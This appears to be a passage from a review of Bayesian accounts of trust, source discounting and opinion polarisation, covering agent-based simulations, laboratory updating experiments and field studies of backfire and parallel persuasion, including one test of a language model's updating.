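When agents debate several issues, agreement on one can carry over to another. Vicente and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a ring, where each could influence only its neighbours, and gave them between 1 and 1,000 issues to discuss. An agreement had 1 per cent of the effect of a disagreement. With few issues, the agents formed factions with extreme and opposite views, and with many issues their opinions stayed moderate. When they discussed a single issue, the ring moved towards consensus if agents learned only from disagreement, but if agreement had any weight, the factions reinforced themselves and froze.

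Learners who suspect garbling give agreement more weight relative to disagreement, which may favour factions. But they also change their beliefs less at every step, which the ring model does not allow for.

The 2026 model by Caticha and colleagues adds trust, which each learner revises over time. They ran eight simulations of 400 agents discussing five issues. At the start, the agents' opinions and trust were random, and the error rates they expected of each other ranged from 24 to 76 per cent. After each agent had sent every other an average of 500 messages, the population had divided into two camps, though nothing had distinguished their members beforehand. Agents agreed with and trusted members of their own camp, and disagreed with and distrusted members of the other.

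As we would expect, the agents formed two camps rather than more. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so any two agents who contradict a third on every question must agree with each other. An agent that thinks a speaker is usually wrong treats what the speaker says as evidence for the opposite, which pushes the two further apart on every issue.

Caticha and colleagues modelled tolerance in simulations of 40 agents by making some of them perceive every message as closer to their own opinion than it was. When this shift was large and common enough, trust spread and the whole group reached consensus. With little or no shift, the group divided into two camps, and a shift in the opposite direction produced general distrust. When the agents also had arbitrary group labels and a bias towards their own group, the camps could form along those labels.

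An agent's response to a single answer in this model follows Bayes' rule closely, but its final certainty does not. Every agent heard each of the others answer the same question about 100 times and counted each answer as new evidence. Like Laputa, the model also discards the link between an opinion and the trust that depends on it. Exact Bayesians would probably still divide to some extent, because in around half of their initial opinions of each other, the agents put the error rate above one half, which can drive two agents apart.

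### When people choose their sources

In these simulations, chance or a fixed network determines who hears whom. Martinez and Tenev (2020), in *Optimal Echo Chambers*, ask what a Bayesian would do if she could choose. She wants to estimate a number and will hear from only one source. She cannot tell accurate sources from inaccurate ones, but she can restrict herself to reports within a chosen distance of her own estimate, for instance by picking a newspaper whose views she knows.

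Restricting the range improves the average quality of what she hears. The tourist, whose estimate was 0.4, thought that 70 per cent of residents were informed and the rest were guessing. If she listens only to residents whose answers lie between 0.2 and 0.6, the informed share rises to 83 per cent, because most informed answers fall in this range and most guesses do not. But she will then never hear an answer of 0.7, even if it is right. Martinez and Tenev prove that if the poor sources are inaccurate enough, the best range is always limited, so she does better in an echo chamber. The best range balances the credibility of nearby reports against the usefulness of distant ones.

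Such echo chambers can bring a population's beliefs closer together. If people's beliefs are right on average after they have listened, those who listen only within the best range end up less spread out, on average, than those who listen to anyone. This is because people learn less from distant and doubtful reports, so their beliefs stay closer to where they started. The result can reverse for people whose starting estimate is very far from the truth, since no report within their range would correct them enough.

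The model follows only one choice and one message, so it shows that avoiding distant views can be a sensible use of limited attention, but not what happens if people keep choosing sources as their opinions change. Martinez and Tenev find that equally confident people would choose each other, but note that these links might not last.

### Noise that is really there

In most of these simulations, agents suspect that reports are garbled when they are not. Martins's agents report their estimates exactly, and O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists never falsify data. Real noise affects groups differently, and can do so even when nobody suspects it.

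In Banerjee and Compte's model, each person starts with an estimate of some quantity and repeatedly averages it with what she hears from her neighbours. She always mishears them by the same small error. If two people each hear the other's estimate as one percentage point too high and simply adopt what they hear, their estimates rise by a point every round without limit. If each instead gives her first estimate a weight of 10 per cent in every round, the rise levels off at nine points.

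Banerjee and Compte let people choose how much weight to give their first opinions in every round, to make their final opinions as accurate as possible on average, given what everyone else does. Without noise, they choose zero and reach consensus. With any noise, everyone gives her first opinion some weight, so disagreement never disappears. The weight is roughly proportional to the cube root of the variance of the noise, so even slight noise makes it surprisingly large. For two people, if the standard deviation of the noise is only 3 per cent as large as that of their first opinions, each gives her first opinion a weight of about 11 per cent. When the noise is small, this weight causes more of the disagreement than the noise does.

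People choose weights that are too low for the group, because each ignores the errors she passes on to others. When a single link joins two close-knit clusters, low weights bring people within each cluster close to agreement but leave a wide gap between the clusters. Uncertainty about how well informed others are does not have the same effect as noise. When it is the only difficulty, people who know the precision of their own information can still reach an accurate consensus by averaging.

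All of this concerns averaging rules, which Banerjee and Compte describe as non-Bayesian. A Bayesian's current belief already includes her first opinion, so she has no reason to add it again every round. The result shows why someone who can only average might do well to be stubborn, even if she never rejects a message for being too far from her own view.

When people do reject distant views, noise can help a group to agree. *Noise and opinion dynamics* (Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) adds random errors to the messages in a bounded confidence model, where agents take messages within a cut-off distance of their own view at face value and ignore the rest. An error sometimes makes a distant speaker seem close enough to listen to. If two groups are 0.14 apart, the cut-off is 0.055 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about one in 22 messages between the groups gets through.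 With a moderate cut-off, this can be enough to bring the groups together.

Steiglechner and colleagues also started their agents from survey data on concern about climate change. The agents converged on high concern most readily when the messages were somewhat noisy and the agents somewhat closed to distant views. Other kinds of noise, such as random changes in an agent's own opinion, did not have this effect. Earlier studies they review found that even very small amounts of noise can dissolve the clusters typical of bounded confidence models. So Martins's seven opinions might not persist if his agents sometimes misheard each other.

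Justified suspicion can also protect a group. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a 2015 model by Holman and Bruner in which one member of a scientific community always reports inflated results for the worse option, as a company might. The community does better if its members can give less weight to sources whose data fit badly with what they already believe. The biased member still influences some scientists, who then find its data plausible. The community can split in this model too, but its beliefs are more accurate than if everyone had trusted every report.

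## Whether people discount messages in this way

Whether real groups would divide like the simulated ones depends partly on whether people weigh each other's messages as the models assume. Psychologists and economists have tested several of these assumptions separately in the laboratory. Most tests show whether people move in the predicted direction, but fewer show whether they move by the predicted amount.

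### Advice from near and far

In a typical experiment on advice, participants estimate a quantity, see somebody else's estimate and may then revise their own. Researchers measure the influence of the advice by how much of the gap between the two estimates the participant closes. Someone who estimates 40, sees 60 and revises to 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Under Martins's rule for speakers who may be guessing, a listener gives an answer less weight the further it is from her own. The tourist who asked residents about visits to the museum gives an answer a weight of 0.42 if it differs from hers by 0.1, 0.20 if it differs by 0.3 and 0.006 if it differs by 0.5.

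In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked people when historical events had taken place and then showed them other people's answers. Participants gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own answer, and more knowledgeable participants discounted it more. Both results fit the rule, under which a listener who is surer of her own estimate dismisses people over smaller disagreements.

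Yaniv's participants also gave their own answers more weight than the advice. This can be reasonable if some advisers may be guessing, and the tourist never gives a resident a weight above 0.43. The advice made the participants more accurate, but they would have gained more by using it better, so they discounted it more than its quality justified.

In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 participants another person's answers to 15 factual questions and how confident that person was. Answers close to the participant's own mainly raised the participant's confidence. Moderately different answers had the most influence, and very different answers had less.

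One result conflicts with Martins's rule, which gives the closest advice the most weight. *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave very close advice less weight than moderately distant advice. When the advice nearly matched their estimate, people often left the estimate alone and became more confident in it. A Bayesian would also become more confident, but would adjust the estimate slightly. Perhaps participants did not think such a small adjustment worth making.

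The weight people give a message can fall as the gap grows even if they don't suspect guessing. A listener who expects errors with exponential tails moves at most a fixed distance, which is a smaller share of a larger gap. Experiments can tell the two models apart by measuring how far people move when the gap is very large. Under the guessing model they should hardly move, while under the exponential model they should move as far as they ever would. In Adams and colleagues' online game, the rule predicted answers poorly when the estimates were far apart, which is where the models disagree most.

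### When a claim surprises the listener

A listener who is unsure of a source should trust it less after it says something she finds unlikely, and the less she trusts it, the less its messages should influence her. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, used experiments with simple communications to test whether people do both. Participants spontaneously revised their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was. Claims also influenced them more when the source seemed reliable.

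The second finding separates the Bayesian account from an older theory of persuasion, the Elaboration Likelihood Model. In that model, a trustworthy source can act as an extra argument that adds to the message's effect. In the Bayesian account, trust determines how much the message counts. Suppose a reliable source is nine times as likely to offer a strong argument for a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and one and a half times as likely to offer a weak one. An unreliable source would offer either argument regardless of whether the claim is true. A listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.50.

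| Chance that the source is reliable | Belief after the strong argument | Belief after the weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

More trust adds 24 percentage points if the argument is strong and only 6 if it is weak. Collins and colleagues review earlier experiments by Hahn and others that found interactions of this kind even in invented scenarios where participants had little at stake. They describe the agreement with Bayes' rule as qualitative, meaning that people's answers fit the predicted pattern but not necessarily the exact values.

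A listener who trusts a source less after a surprising claim may think that bad sources guess, or that they tend to be wrong. Only the second belief could let a single message drive Alice and Bob apart, so it matters whether people ever take a source's claim as evidence for the opposite.

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, designed a task that bears on this. Participants played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide, again and again, whether a green or a blue policy was better. The better one changed at random. Each time, they saw how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue, chose a policy and rated their confidence, with a reward for being right and for reporting their confidence faithfully. They did not know what kind of station they were watching. There were four:

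- At the helpful station, each expert endorsed the better policy 75 per cent of the time.
- At the random station, they did so 50 per cent of the time.
- At the opposite station, they did so 25 per cent of the time.
- At the blue-biased station, they endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time if blue was better, and 50 per cent of the time if green was.

The table gives the probability that blue is better for somebody who knows which station she is watching.

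| Experts endorsing blue | Helpful | Random | Opposite | Blue-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.95 |

A narrow majority for blue at the blue-biased station is evidence for green, because the station would usually have endorsed a good blue policy by a wider margin.

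In one version of the task, participants learned after each choice which policy had been better, while in the other they received only an unreliable hint. With full feedback, they generally learned to tell the sources apart and respond to each accordingly, and their stated trust in the stations reflected this. With unreliable hints, they could still distinguish lying sources from helpful ones, but they struggled to notice slant. A person who mistakes the blue-biased station for a helpful one will put the chance that blue is better at 0.75 after a narrow majority, when it should be 0.19. People who make this mistake discount the source too little, and slant is the hardest kind of garbling to detect outside the laboratory.

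So people can learn to reverse a message, as Bob did with the source he expected to mislead him. But participants began by assuming that a new source was helpful, and actively distrusted it only after it gave them reason to. They also had outside evidence about the truth, whereas Bob's distrust came only from a claim he disbelieved.

Schulz and colleagues compared participants with a Bayesian model trial by trial, so they tested the speed of learning as well as its direction. But they fitted nine parameters to people's behaviour, including initial trust, forgetting and a tendency to update faster towards one kind of opinion than another. The close match therefore supports the model's general form more than any exact prediction. Using an invented planet removed political loyalty and prior knowledge, which made the learning easier to measure but less like following the news.

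### Choosing one explanation instead of weighing several

All the Bayesian listeners discussed so far, including the tourist, average over several explanations of a message. To test whether people do this, Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Models*, gave participants data that competing models could explain. The most common rule was to give all the weight to the model that fitted the data best. Some participants spread their weight over several models, as a Bayesian would, but often with a systematic bias.

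If the tourist used the most common rule, she would ask only whether an informed person or a guesser was more likely to give the resident's answer. An informed person is more likely to give it up to a gap of 0.20.

| Gap between the two estimates | She moves, weighing both explanations | She moves, choosing the better-fitting one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0 |
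| 0.4 | 0.022 | 0 |

A listener who chooses one explanation replaces the gradual rule with the sharp cut-off of a bounded confidence model, and so discounts moderate disagreement too little and larger disagreement too much. People who reason about their sources could therefore split permanently, as in bounded confidence models, provided they settle on a single explanation each time.

The same habit can make people surer whatever they hear. Alice was 90 per cent sure of a claim, and thought a good source would be right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent. If the source asserts the claim, a good source is the better explanation, and her belief rises to 0.988. If the source denies it, a bad source is the better explanation, and because a bad source is usually wrong, she counts the denial as support and her belief rises to 0.973. A Bayesian with the same views would have fallen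 to 0.847 after the denial. Aina and Schneider found that biased weighting often made participants more certain regardless of the data. This pattern breaks the rule that nobody can expect to become more convinced on average.

### Moving in the predicted directions

Jern and colleagues used a network analysis to predict when two people's beliefs should move in the same direction and when they may move in opposite directions. They first applied it to eight earlier studies in which people's beliefs had diverged, on subjects including the death penalty, caffeine, nuclear power and the assassination of President Kennedy. Six of the studies had given participants mixed evidence, and two had given them a single item of evidence.

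In their account of the death penalty experiment, a participant might have assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most researchers disagree with the participant. Suppose the probability that a study finds a deterrent effect is 0.9 if the death penalty does deter crime and researchers expect it to, 0.1 if it doesn't and they don't expect it to, and 0.5 if the researchers' expectations are wrong. Participants read two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't.

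A supporter of the death penalty thinks researchers doubt that it deters. For her, the pair of results has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the death penalty deters and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it does not, so her belief rises from 0.80 to 0.92. An opponent thinks researchers expect it to deter. For him, the two probabilities are swapped, and his belief falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Each thinks biased researchers would have produced the unwelcome result anyway, and gives more weight to the welcome one because it went against their bias.

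This shows that a Bayesian could have reacted as the participants did, but not that the participants reasoned this way, because an analyst who can choose assumptions after seeing the results can explain many patterns. Jern and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, comparing how people's beliefs changed under different conditions with the directions that the networks predict. People's beliefs tended to move in those directions. The networks' predictions cover only whether a belief rises or falls, so people could match them and still change their minds much more or much less than a Bayesian would.

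### Doubting information that is accurate

Economists have a standard way to measure how much people update their beliefs. A participant learns that one bag contains, say, 70 per cent red balls and another contains 30 per cent. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws a ball from it and asks how likely it is that the ball came from the mostly red bag. The participant knows exactly how reliable the ball's colour is as a message, so she has no reason to distrust it unless she doubts the experimenter. A red ball should raise her probability for the mostly red bag from 0.50 to 0.70.

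Many experiments of this type have found that people change their beliefs too little when a signal should change them substantially. Suspicion that the signals are garbled would explain this. Noor and Yang describe an experiment in which Hu (2026) compared people's beliefs after sequences of signals of different lengths. In that experiment, 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust what they had been told about how the signals arose.

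Sequences help because someone who doubts the description learns about it as the signals accumulate. Suppose a participant thinks the description has a 0.6 chance of being true, and that otherwise the colours are a coin toss. Her belief goes to 0.62 after one red ball, 0.72 after two and 0.85 after four, compared with 0.70, 0.84 and 0.97 for a participant with no doubts. Each red ball after the first adds a little less to her log-odds, while it adds the same amount every time for the participant with no doubts. Anyone without complete confidence in the description fails the test, whether their doubt is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so the figure of 95 per cent shows how common doubt is but not how strong.

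Noor and Yang's own model makes the more distinctive prediction that a rarer message can arouse more suspicion, as in the example of the sibling's unexpected text. They cite Saeed, who found that people update less on average when a signal is rarer under both possibilities, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio are the same.

Rare signals may also be harder to interpret. One red ball in one draw has a probability of 0.70 from the mostly red bag and 0.30 from the other. Five red balls in nine draws have probabilities of only 0.17 and 0.07. Both samples should lead to a belief of 0.70 that the bag is the mostly red one, but the second takes much more arithmetic. In *Decomposing Belief Updating*, Saeed (2026) registered a plan to address this difficulty. It called for 800 participants in four groups, one of which would see the correct probabilities of the sample before stating a belief.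 If people in that group still underreact to rare samples, poor calculation of the probabilities cannot be the reason.

Doubt cannot account for every departure from Bayes' rule in these tasks. *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals* (Thaler, 2021) tested a wider range of signals than earlier experiments had, and found that people changed their beliefs too little after strong signals but too much after sufficiently weak ones. The table shows the beliefs that two kinds of doubt would produce in somebody who starts at 0.50.

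| Stated reliability | Complete trust | Suspects that one signal in ten is inverted | Half believes the description, otherwise expects 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Suspecting that messages are inverted makes people cautious about every signal, so it cannot explain why they changed their beliefs too much after weak ones. The last column fits the pattern, because a person who expects most sources to be fairly good will think a weak source is better than described and a strong one is worse.

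Thaler attributes the pattern to cognitive imprecision, meaning that people perceive a signal's strength only roughly. Participants with more experience, greater cognitive sophistication or less variable answers inferred less from weak signals and more from strong ones. Experience might also build trust in the experimenter, but it is harder to see why cognitive sophistication would. Imprecise perception therefore seems more likely than doubt to be the main cause.

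A stronger objection comes from *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026). Participants saw monthly signals about a firm, knowing that these averaged 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad. They were asked either how likely the firm was to be good or what the next signal would be. The correct answers to the two questions are almost the same, since someone who thinks a firm is 70 per cent likely to be good should forecast 70. Yet 60 per cent of the probability estimates underreacted to the signal and 25 per cent overreacted, while 43 per cent of the forecasts underreacted and 50 per cent overreacted. Someone who discounted the signal out of distrust would underreact in both tasks. The paper attributes most of the gap to different simplifying heuristics in the two tasks.

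People may also doubt their own reasoning. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, gave participants a series of updating tasks and then asked whether, when new information arrived, they would rather rely on the belief they had reached or look at the old signals again. Sixty-eight per cent wanted to look again, and the preference was stronger among those less confident in their conclusions. A participant who gives a cautious answer in a task with bags and balls may therefore trust the draws but doubt her own calculations.

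People who are confident in their prior can discount new information even where Bayes' rule allows no discounting. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed participants a black-and-white grid whose proportions represented the prior, and varied how long they could look at it. Longer viewing made participants surer of the prior but should not have changed its average, which is all that matters to a Bayesian. Yet they gave the prior more weight and the signals less. A second kind of confidence, a narrower belief distribution, should have affected the average update but did not. The experiment suggests that people give a message less weight when they are surer of their prior, which would make them more entrenched than the theory predicts.

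A message that people know to be false should not change their beliefs if its sender would have said the same thing whatever the truth was. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this in online experiments that paid participants for accuracy. False numbers changed beliefs little or not at all, but false stories still had a substantial effect. How fully people discount a worthless message can therefore depend on its form.

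### The same rule in a language model

In their 2026 paper, Caticha and colleagues tested the matching rules for opinion and trust on a large language model, gpt-5.6-luna, set to low reasoning effort. Using a language model lets an experimenter ask the same question thousands of times with one detail changed.

To test opinions, the researchers gave the model six records from an invented archive about a question such as which of two canal locks had opened earlier. They also told it how many of an analyst's last twenty answers had been correct, from none to all. They then measured the effect of a statement from the analyst by comparing how many further records were needed to reverse the model's answer with and without it. Of 550 such effects, 94.7 per cent had the predicted sign, and their rank correlation with the predicted sizes was 0.90.

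In the test of trust, the model gave its opinion on a mild topic, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. It then estimated how likely another agent's judgement was to be sound, before and after that agent agreed or disagreed with the opinion. Of the 712 changes in this estimate, 86.0 per cent had the predicted sign, and the correlation was 0.85.

The researchers fitted one overall scale in each experiment, so the results support the predicted pattern of larger and smaller changes but do not show that the model moved by the right amount overall. The opinion result comes from a single model at a single setting and is not evidence of how people update.

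## What studies of polarisation have found

The claim that shared evidence drives groups apart comes mainly from studies of real disputes, not from laboratory tasks, which show how one person weighs one message. The best known of these studies is Lord, Ross and Lepper's (1979) experiment on the death penalty, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*.

### The death penalty experiment

The three psychologists surveyed 151 undergraduates at Stanford University and chose 48 with strong and consistent views, 24 in favour of the death penalty and 24 against. Each participant read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One found a deterrent effect and the other found none, and the researchers varied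 which method produced which result.

Participants first saw a card that gave only a study's result, and rated how far it had changed their opinions on a scale from −8 to +8. A second card described the method, some criticisms and the replies to them. Participants then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated how far their opinions had changed. They did the same for the other study. The table gives average ratings, which Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint.

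| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in belief that the death penalty deters, from the results alone: | | |
| study that found deterrence | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| study that found none | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| both studies | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the details and criticisms: | | |
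| study that found deterrence | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| study that found none | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| both studies | 1.4 | −1.8 |

Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better. By the end, supporters reported a stronger belief in deterrence and opponents a weaker one. Supporters also reported being 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that social science research "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

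By contrast, the middle rows show that when participants had seen only a result, both groups reported moving towards it, though each moved further towards the result it liked. This is parallel updating by people who discount unwelcome evidence. The groups moved in opposite directions only after they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters then reported a stronger belief in deterrence even after the study that had found no deterrent effect.

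### Reported change and measured change

The participants judged how much their own opinions had changed. To do this accurately, they would have had to remember what they had thought before, and some may have reported how strongly they felt instead. A more direct method is to ask for people's opinions before and after they read the evidence and compare the answers.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies on two controversial issues. Participants again preferred essays that agreed with them, and those with extreme views on the death penalty generally reported the most polarisation. But as Benoît and Dubra (2016) point out in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, the polarisation appeared only in the changes participants reported, not in comparisons of their opinions before and after. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found the same discrepancy, as did one other team. In *Effects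 of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao distinguish people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from those who move from neutral to moderate. They found that people do move from moderate to extreme after mixed evidence, but not often.

Direct comparison has a weakness too, because it could hide some polarisation. Someone who already gives the most extreme answer on a seven-point scale cannot give a more extreme one afterwards, and these experiments recruit people with strong views.

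Guess and Coppock think the original experiment had a more basic flaw. Everybody read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect it had. In 2014 they repeated the experiment online with 118 people who read one study on each side. When they analysed the results as Lord and colleagues had, they found the same pattern, with reported changes two to three times as large as in 1979. But these 118 people were part of a larger experiment with 686 participants, which randomly assigned people to read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, two that were inconclusive, or some mixture.

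People who read one report on each side ended with a slightly stronger belief in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive reports. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.28 among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. This may be partly due to chance, but it gives no sign that mixed evidence pushed the groups apart. Guess and Coppock also found that once they compared randomly assigned groups, people moved in the direction of the evidence whichever way they measured change.

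### Two readings that need no bias

Even if mixed evidence did polarise people, their own bias need not be the cause. One explanation by Jern and colleagues relies on biased researchers: participants attribute the unwelcome result to what the researchers expected.

Their other explanation works even if researchers are unbiased. Suppose the death penalty's deterrent effect is very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong, and people call the penalty effective if the effect is fairly or very strong. A study reports the true strength 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. One study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one. The probability of this pair of reports is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the true effect is at either extreme, but only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is one of the middle two. The reports therefore make the middle strengths much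 less likely, and people move towards the extreme they already favoured.

The table shows both explanations worked out with the probabilities that Jern and colleagues use. In the first, each participant is 80 per cent sure of what researchers expect.

| Belief that the death penalty deters | Supporter (biased researchers) | Opponent (biased researchers) | Supporter (strength of effect) | Opponent (strength of effect) |
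|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the study that found deterrence | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| After the other study as well | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

In both cases, each study moves both people in the direction of its result, but the two studies together move them apart. Participants responded to the bare results in this way. Neither explanation can account for supporters whose belief in deterrence grew after they read that there was none. Jern and colleagues note a discrepancy of this kind, but its importance is hard to judge because Lord and colleagues did not report how much the ratings varied.

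Benoît and Dubra ask why whole groups polarise, since chance differences in people's assumptions would bring as many pairs of people together as they drove apart. They argue that earlier evidence has already sorted people by their assumptions. Their main example is an experiment in which the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm. The alarm had put US forces on alert for three minutes before officials realised the mistake. After reading the article, supporters thought deterrence was safer than they had before, and opponents thought it was more dangerous.

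People who think working safeguards matter most will find the article reassuring, while people who think the warning system should not have failed will find it worrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody starts with a probability of 0.50 that deterrence is safe, then hears about an incident in which a warning system failed but the safeguards worked. People who care most about safeguards treat it as 3 to 1 evidence that deterrence is safe and move to 0.75. The others treat it as 3 to 1 evidence that deterrence is dangerous and move to 0.25. If a psychologist then recruits supporters and opponents and tells them about a similar incident, their probabilities move to 0.90 and 0.10. They look biased, but each group has interpreted the second incident in the same way as the first.

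The outcome should be different if the evidence is of a new kind. Suppose the psychologist instead presents an experiment on how people judge risks, which suggests that deterrence is safe, and brain research that suggests the opposite. A person's view of safeguards has little to do with which she finds more convincing, so about half of each group would move up and half down. With the same ratios of 3 to 1, the supporters' average would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 and the opponents' would rise from 0.25 to 0.30.

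Some evidence fits this account. Miller and colleagues found no polarisation on affirmative action, where the arguments seemed less familiar to participants. Plous found the most polarisation among people who reported being most involved in the issue, who had probably seen the most evidence of the same kind. Plous asked people whether breakdowns or safeguards mattered more, and their answers predicted how they updated. Plous thought people chose the answer that suited their opinion, while Benoît and Dubra think people's views on this question had shaped their opinion. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to ask about safeguards long before people had taken a side.

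### Opposed groups usually move in the same direction

The 2014 death penalty experiment was one of three in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, a paper Guess and Coppock circulated in 2018. Backlash, or backfire, means that people move away from the message they receive. In the second experiment, 1,169 people (the count in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage. In the third, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw evidence for or against gun control about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. The table shows how far the evidence moved people who already supported or opposed each policy, after adjusting for their other characteristics.

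| What people answered | Evidence | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty deters (1 to 7), per report | For | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| | Against | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Preferred minimum wage in dollars, two videos on one side instead of one on each | For | +1.40 | +0.60 |
| | Against | −1.70 | −0.70 |
| Share who want stricter gun laws | For | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| | Against | −0.07 | −0.03 |

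Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The exception was a tiny increase in support for gun control among supporters who saw evidence against it, which could easily be due to chance. In the death penalty experiment, both supporters and opponents changed their views more when the evidence contradicted them. A Bayesian should do this, because she learns more from evidence she did not expect. But the pattern may also reflect the limits of the scale, since supporters near the top had more room to move down than up.

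Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some people's opinions can move in the opposite direction to the average. If many had, opinions would usually be more spread out among people who saw the evidence than among those who did not. Opinions on gun control were not more spread out, and for the most part neither were those on the death penalty. In the minimum wage experiment, however, preferred wages had a standard deviation of $4.28 among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos and $2.77 among those who watched neutral ones. This may be because some people's opinions moved in opposite directions, or because some moved further than others in the same direction.

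Much of the belief that corrections backfire comes from an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Benoît and Dubra point out that the correction said Saddam Hussein had decided to destroy his chemical weapons, but not that he had done so. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a follow-up with a simpler correction and question, the effect disappeared. They suggested that this might be because of the new wording, or because fewer Republicans believed in the weapons by then.

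Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. They chose polarised issues because backfire should be most likely there. Guess and Coppock, however, cite two studies, one a replication of the other, in which correcting myths about vaccines lowered the stated intention to vaccinate among people already wary of vaccines. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans.

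In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock uses randomised trials to argue that nearly everyone moves at least a little in the direction of new information. One experiment, described in the 2021 draft of the book, used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax. In an online sample, the article raised support for the tax on a seven-point scale by 1.13 among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among people who work in or around government, it raised support by 0.52 among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats. Across the experiments in the book, between a third and a half of the initial effect usually remained after ten days.

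Opinion polls often show parallel movement too. In Pew Research Center surveys, support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups that Coppock's 2019 draft examines, by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 88 to 98 per cent among Republicans and from 30 to 81 per cent among Democrats. The rise among Democrats was far larger in percentage points, but the two were similar in log-odds, at 1.9 for Republicans and 2.3 for Democrats.

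Abortion is an exception. Average views among Republicans and Democrats were nearly identical in the 1970s and 1980s, and the parties have since moved in opposite directions. Polls of this kind sample different people each time, so they cannot show whether individuals changed their minds or changed parties, and they do not record which messages people had heard.

Recent experiments can tailor messages to each person. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used language models to write political messages, and found that persuasive messages made some people's attitudes more moderate but had less effect on their willingness to extend democratic rights and courtesies to opponents. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment with counterarguments based on each participant's beliefs and concerns. Mild counterarguments to deeply held views made people less certain. Vitriolic ones made their attitudes more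 extreme, as older theories of backfire predicted.

### What parallel movement says about distrust

The theory that people discount messages from sources they distrust predicts these results, as long as people think a source is right more often than wrong. Those who trust the source less then change their beliefs less, but in the same direction as those who trust it more.

Two people can change their beliefs by the same number of percentage points while trusting a source to different degrees. Suppose a supporter of a policy gives it a 0.90 chance of working, and an opponent gives it 0.20. They then read a report that concludes it works. The supporter thinks such reports are right 80 per cent of the time, and the opponent thinks 60 per cent. The supporter's belief rises to 0.97 and the opponent's to 0.27. Both rise by seven percentage points, but the supporter's log-odds rise by 1.39 and the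 opponent's by only 0.41.

In the flat tax experiment, the article moved Republicans in the online sample about twice as far as Democrats, a difference of more than two standard errors. We would expect this if Democrats gave less weight to a Republican senator. It could also mean that Republicans found the arguments more appealing or were in a part of the scale where answers change easily.

Someone who distrusts a source almost completely will barely change their beliefs in response to it. Coppock gives the example of a climate sceptic who assigns global warming a probability of 0.01, and thinks scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. A report of warming raises her belief to 0.0101, a change towards the evidence that is too small for any survey to detect.

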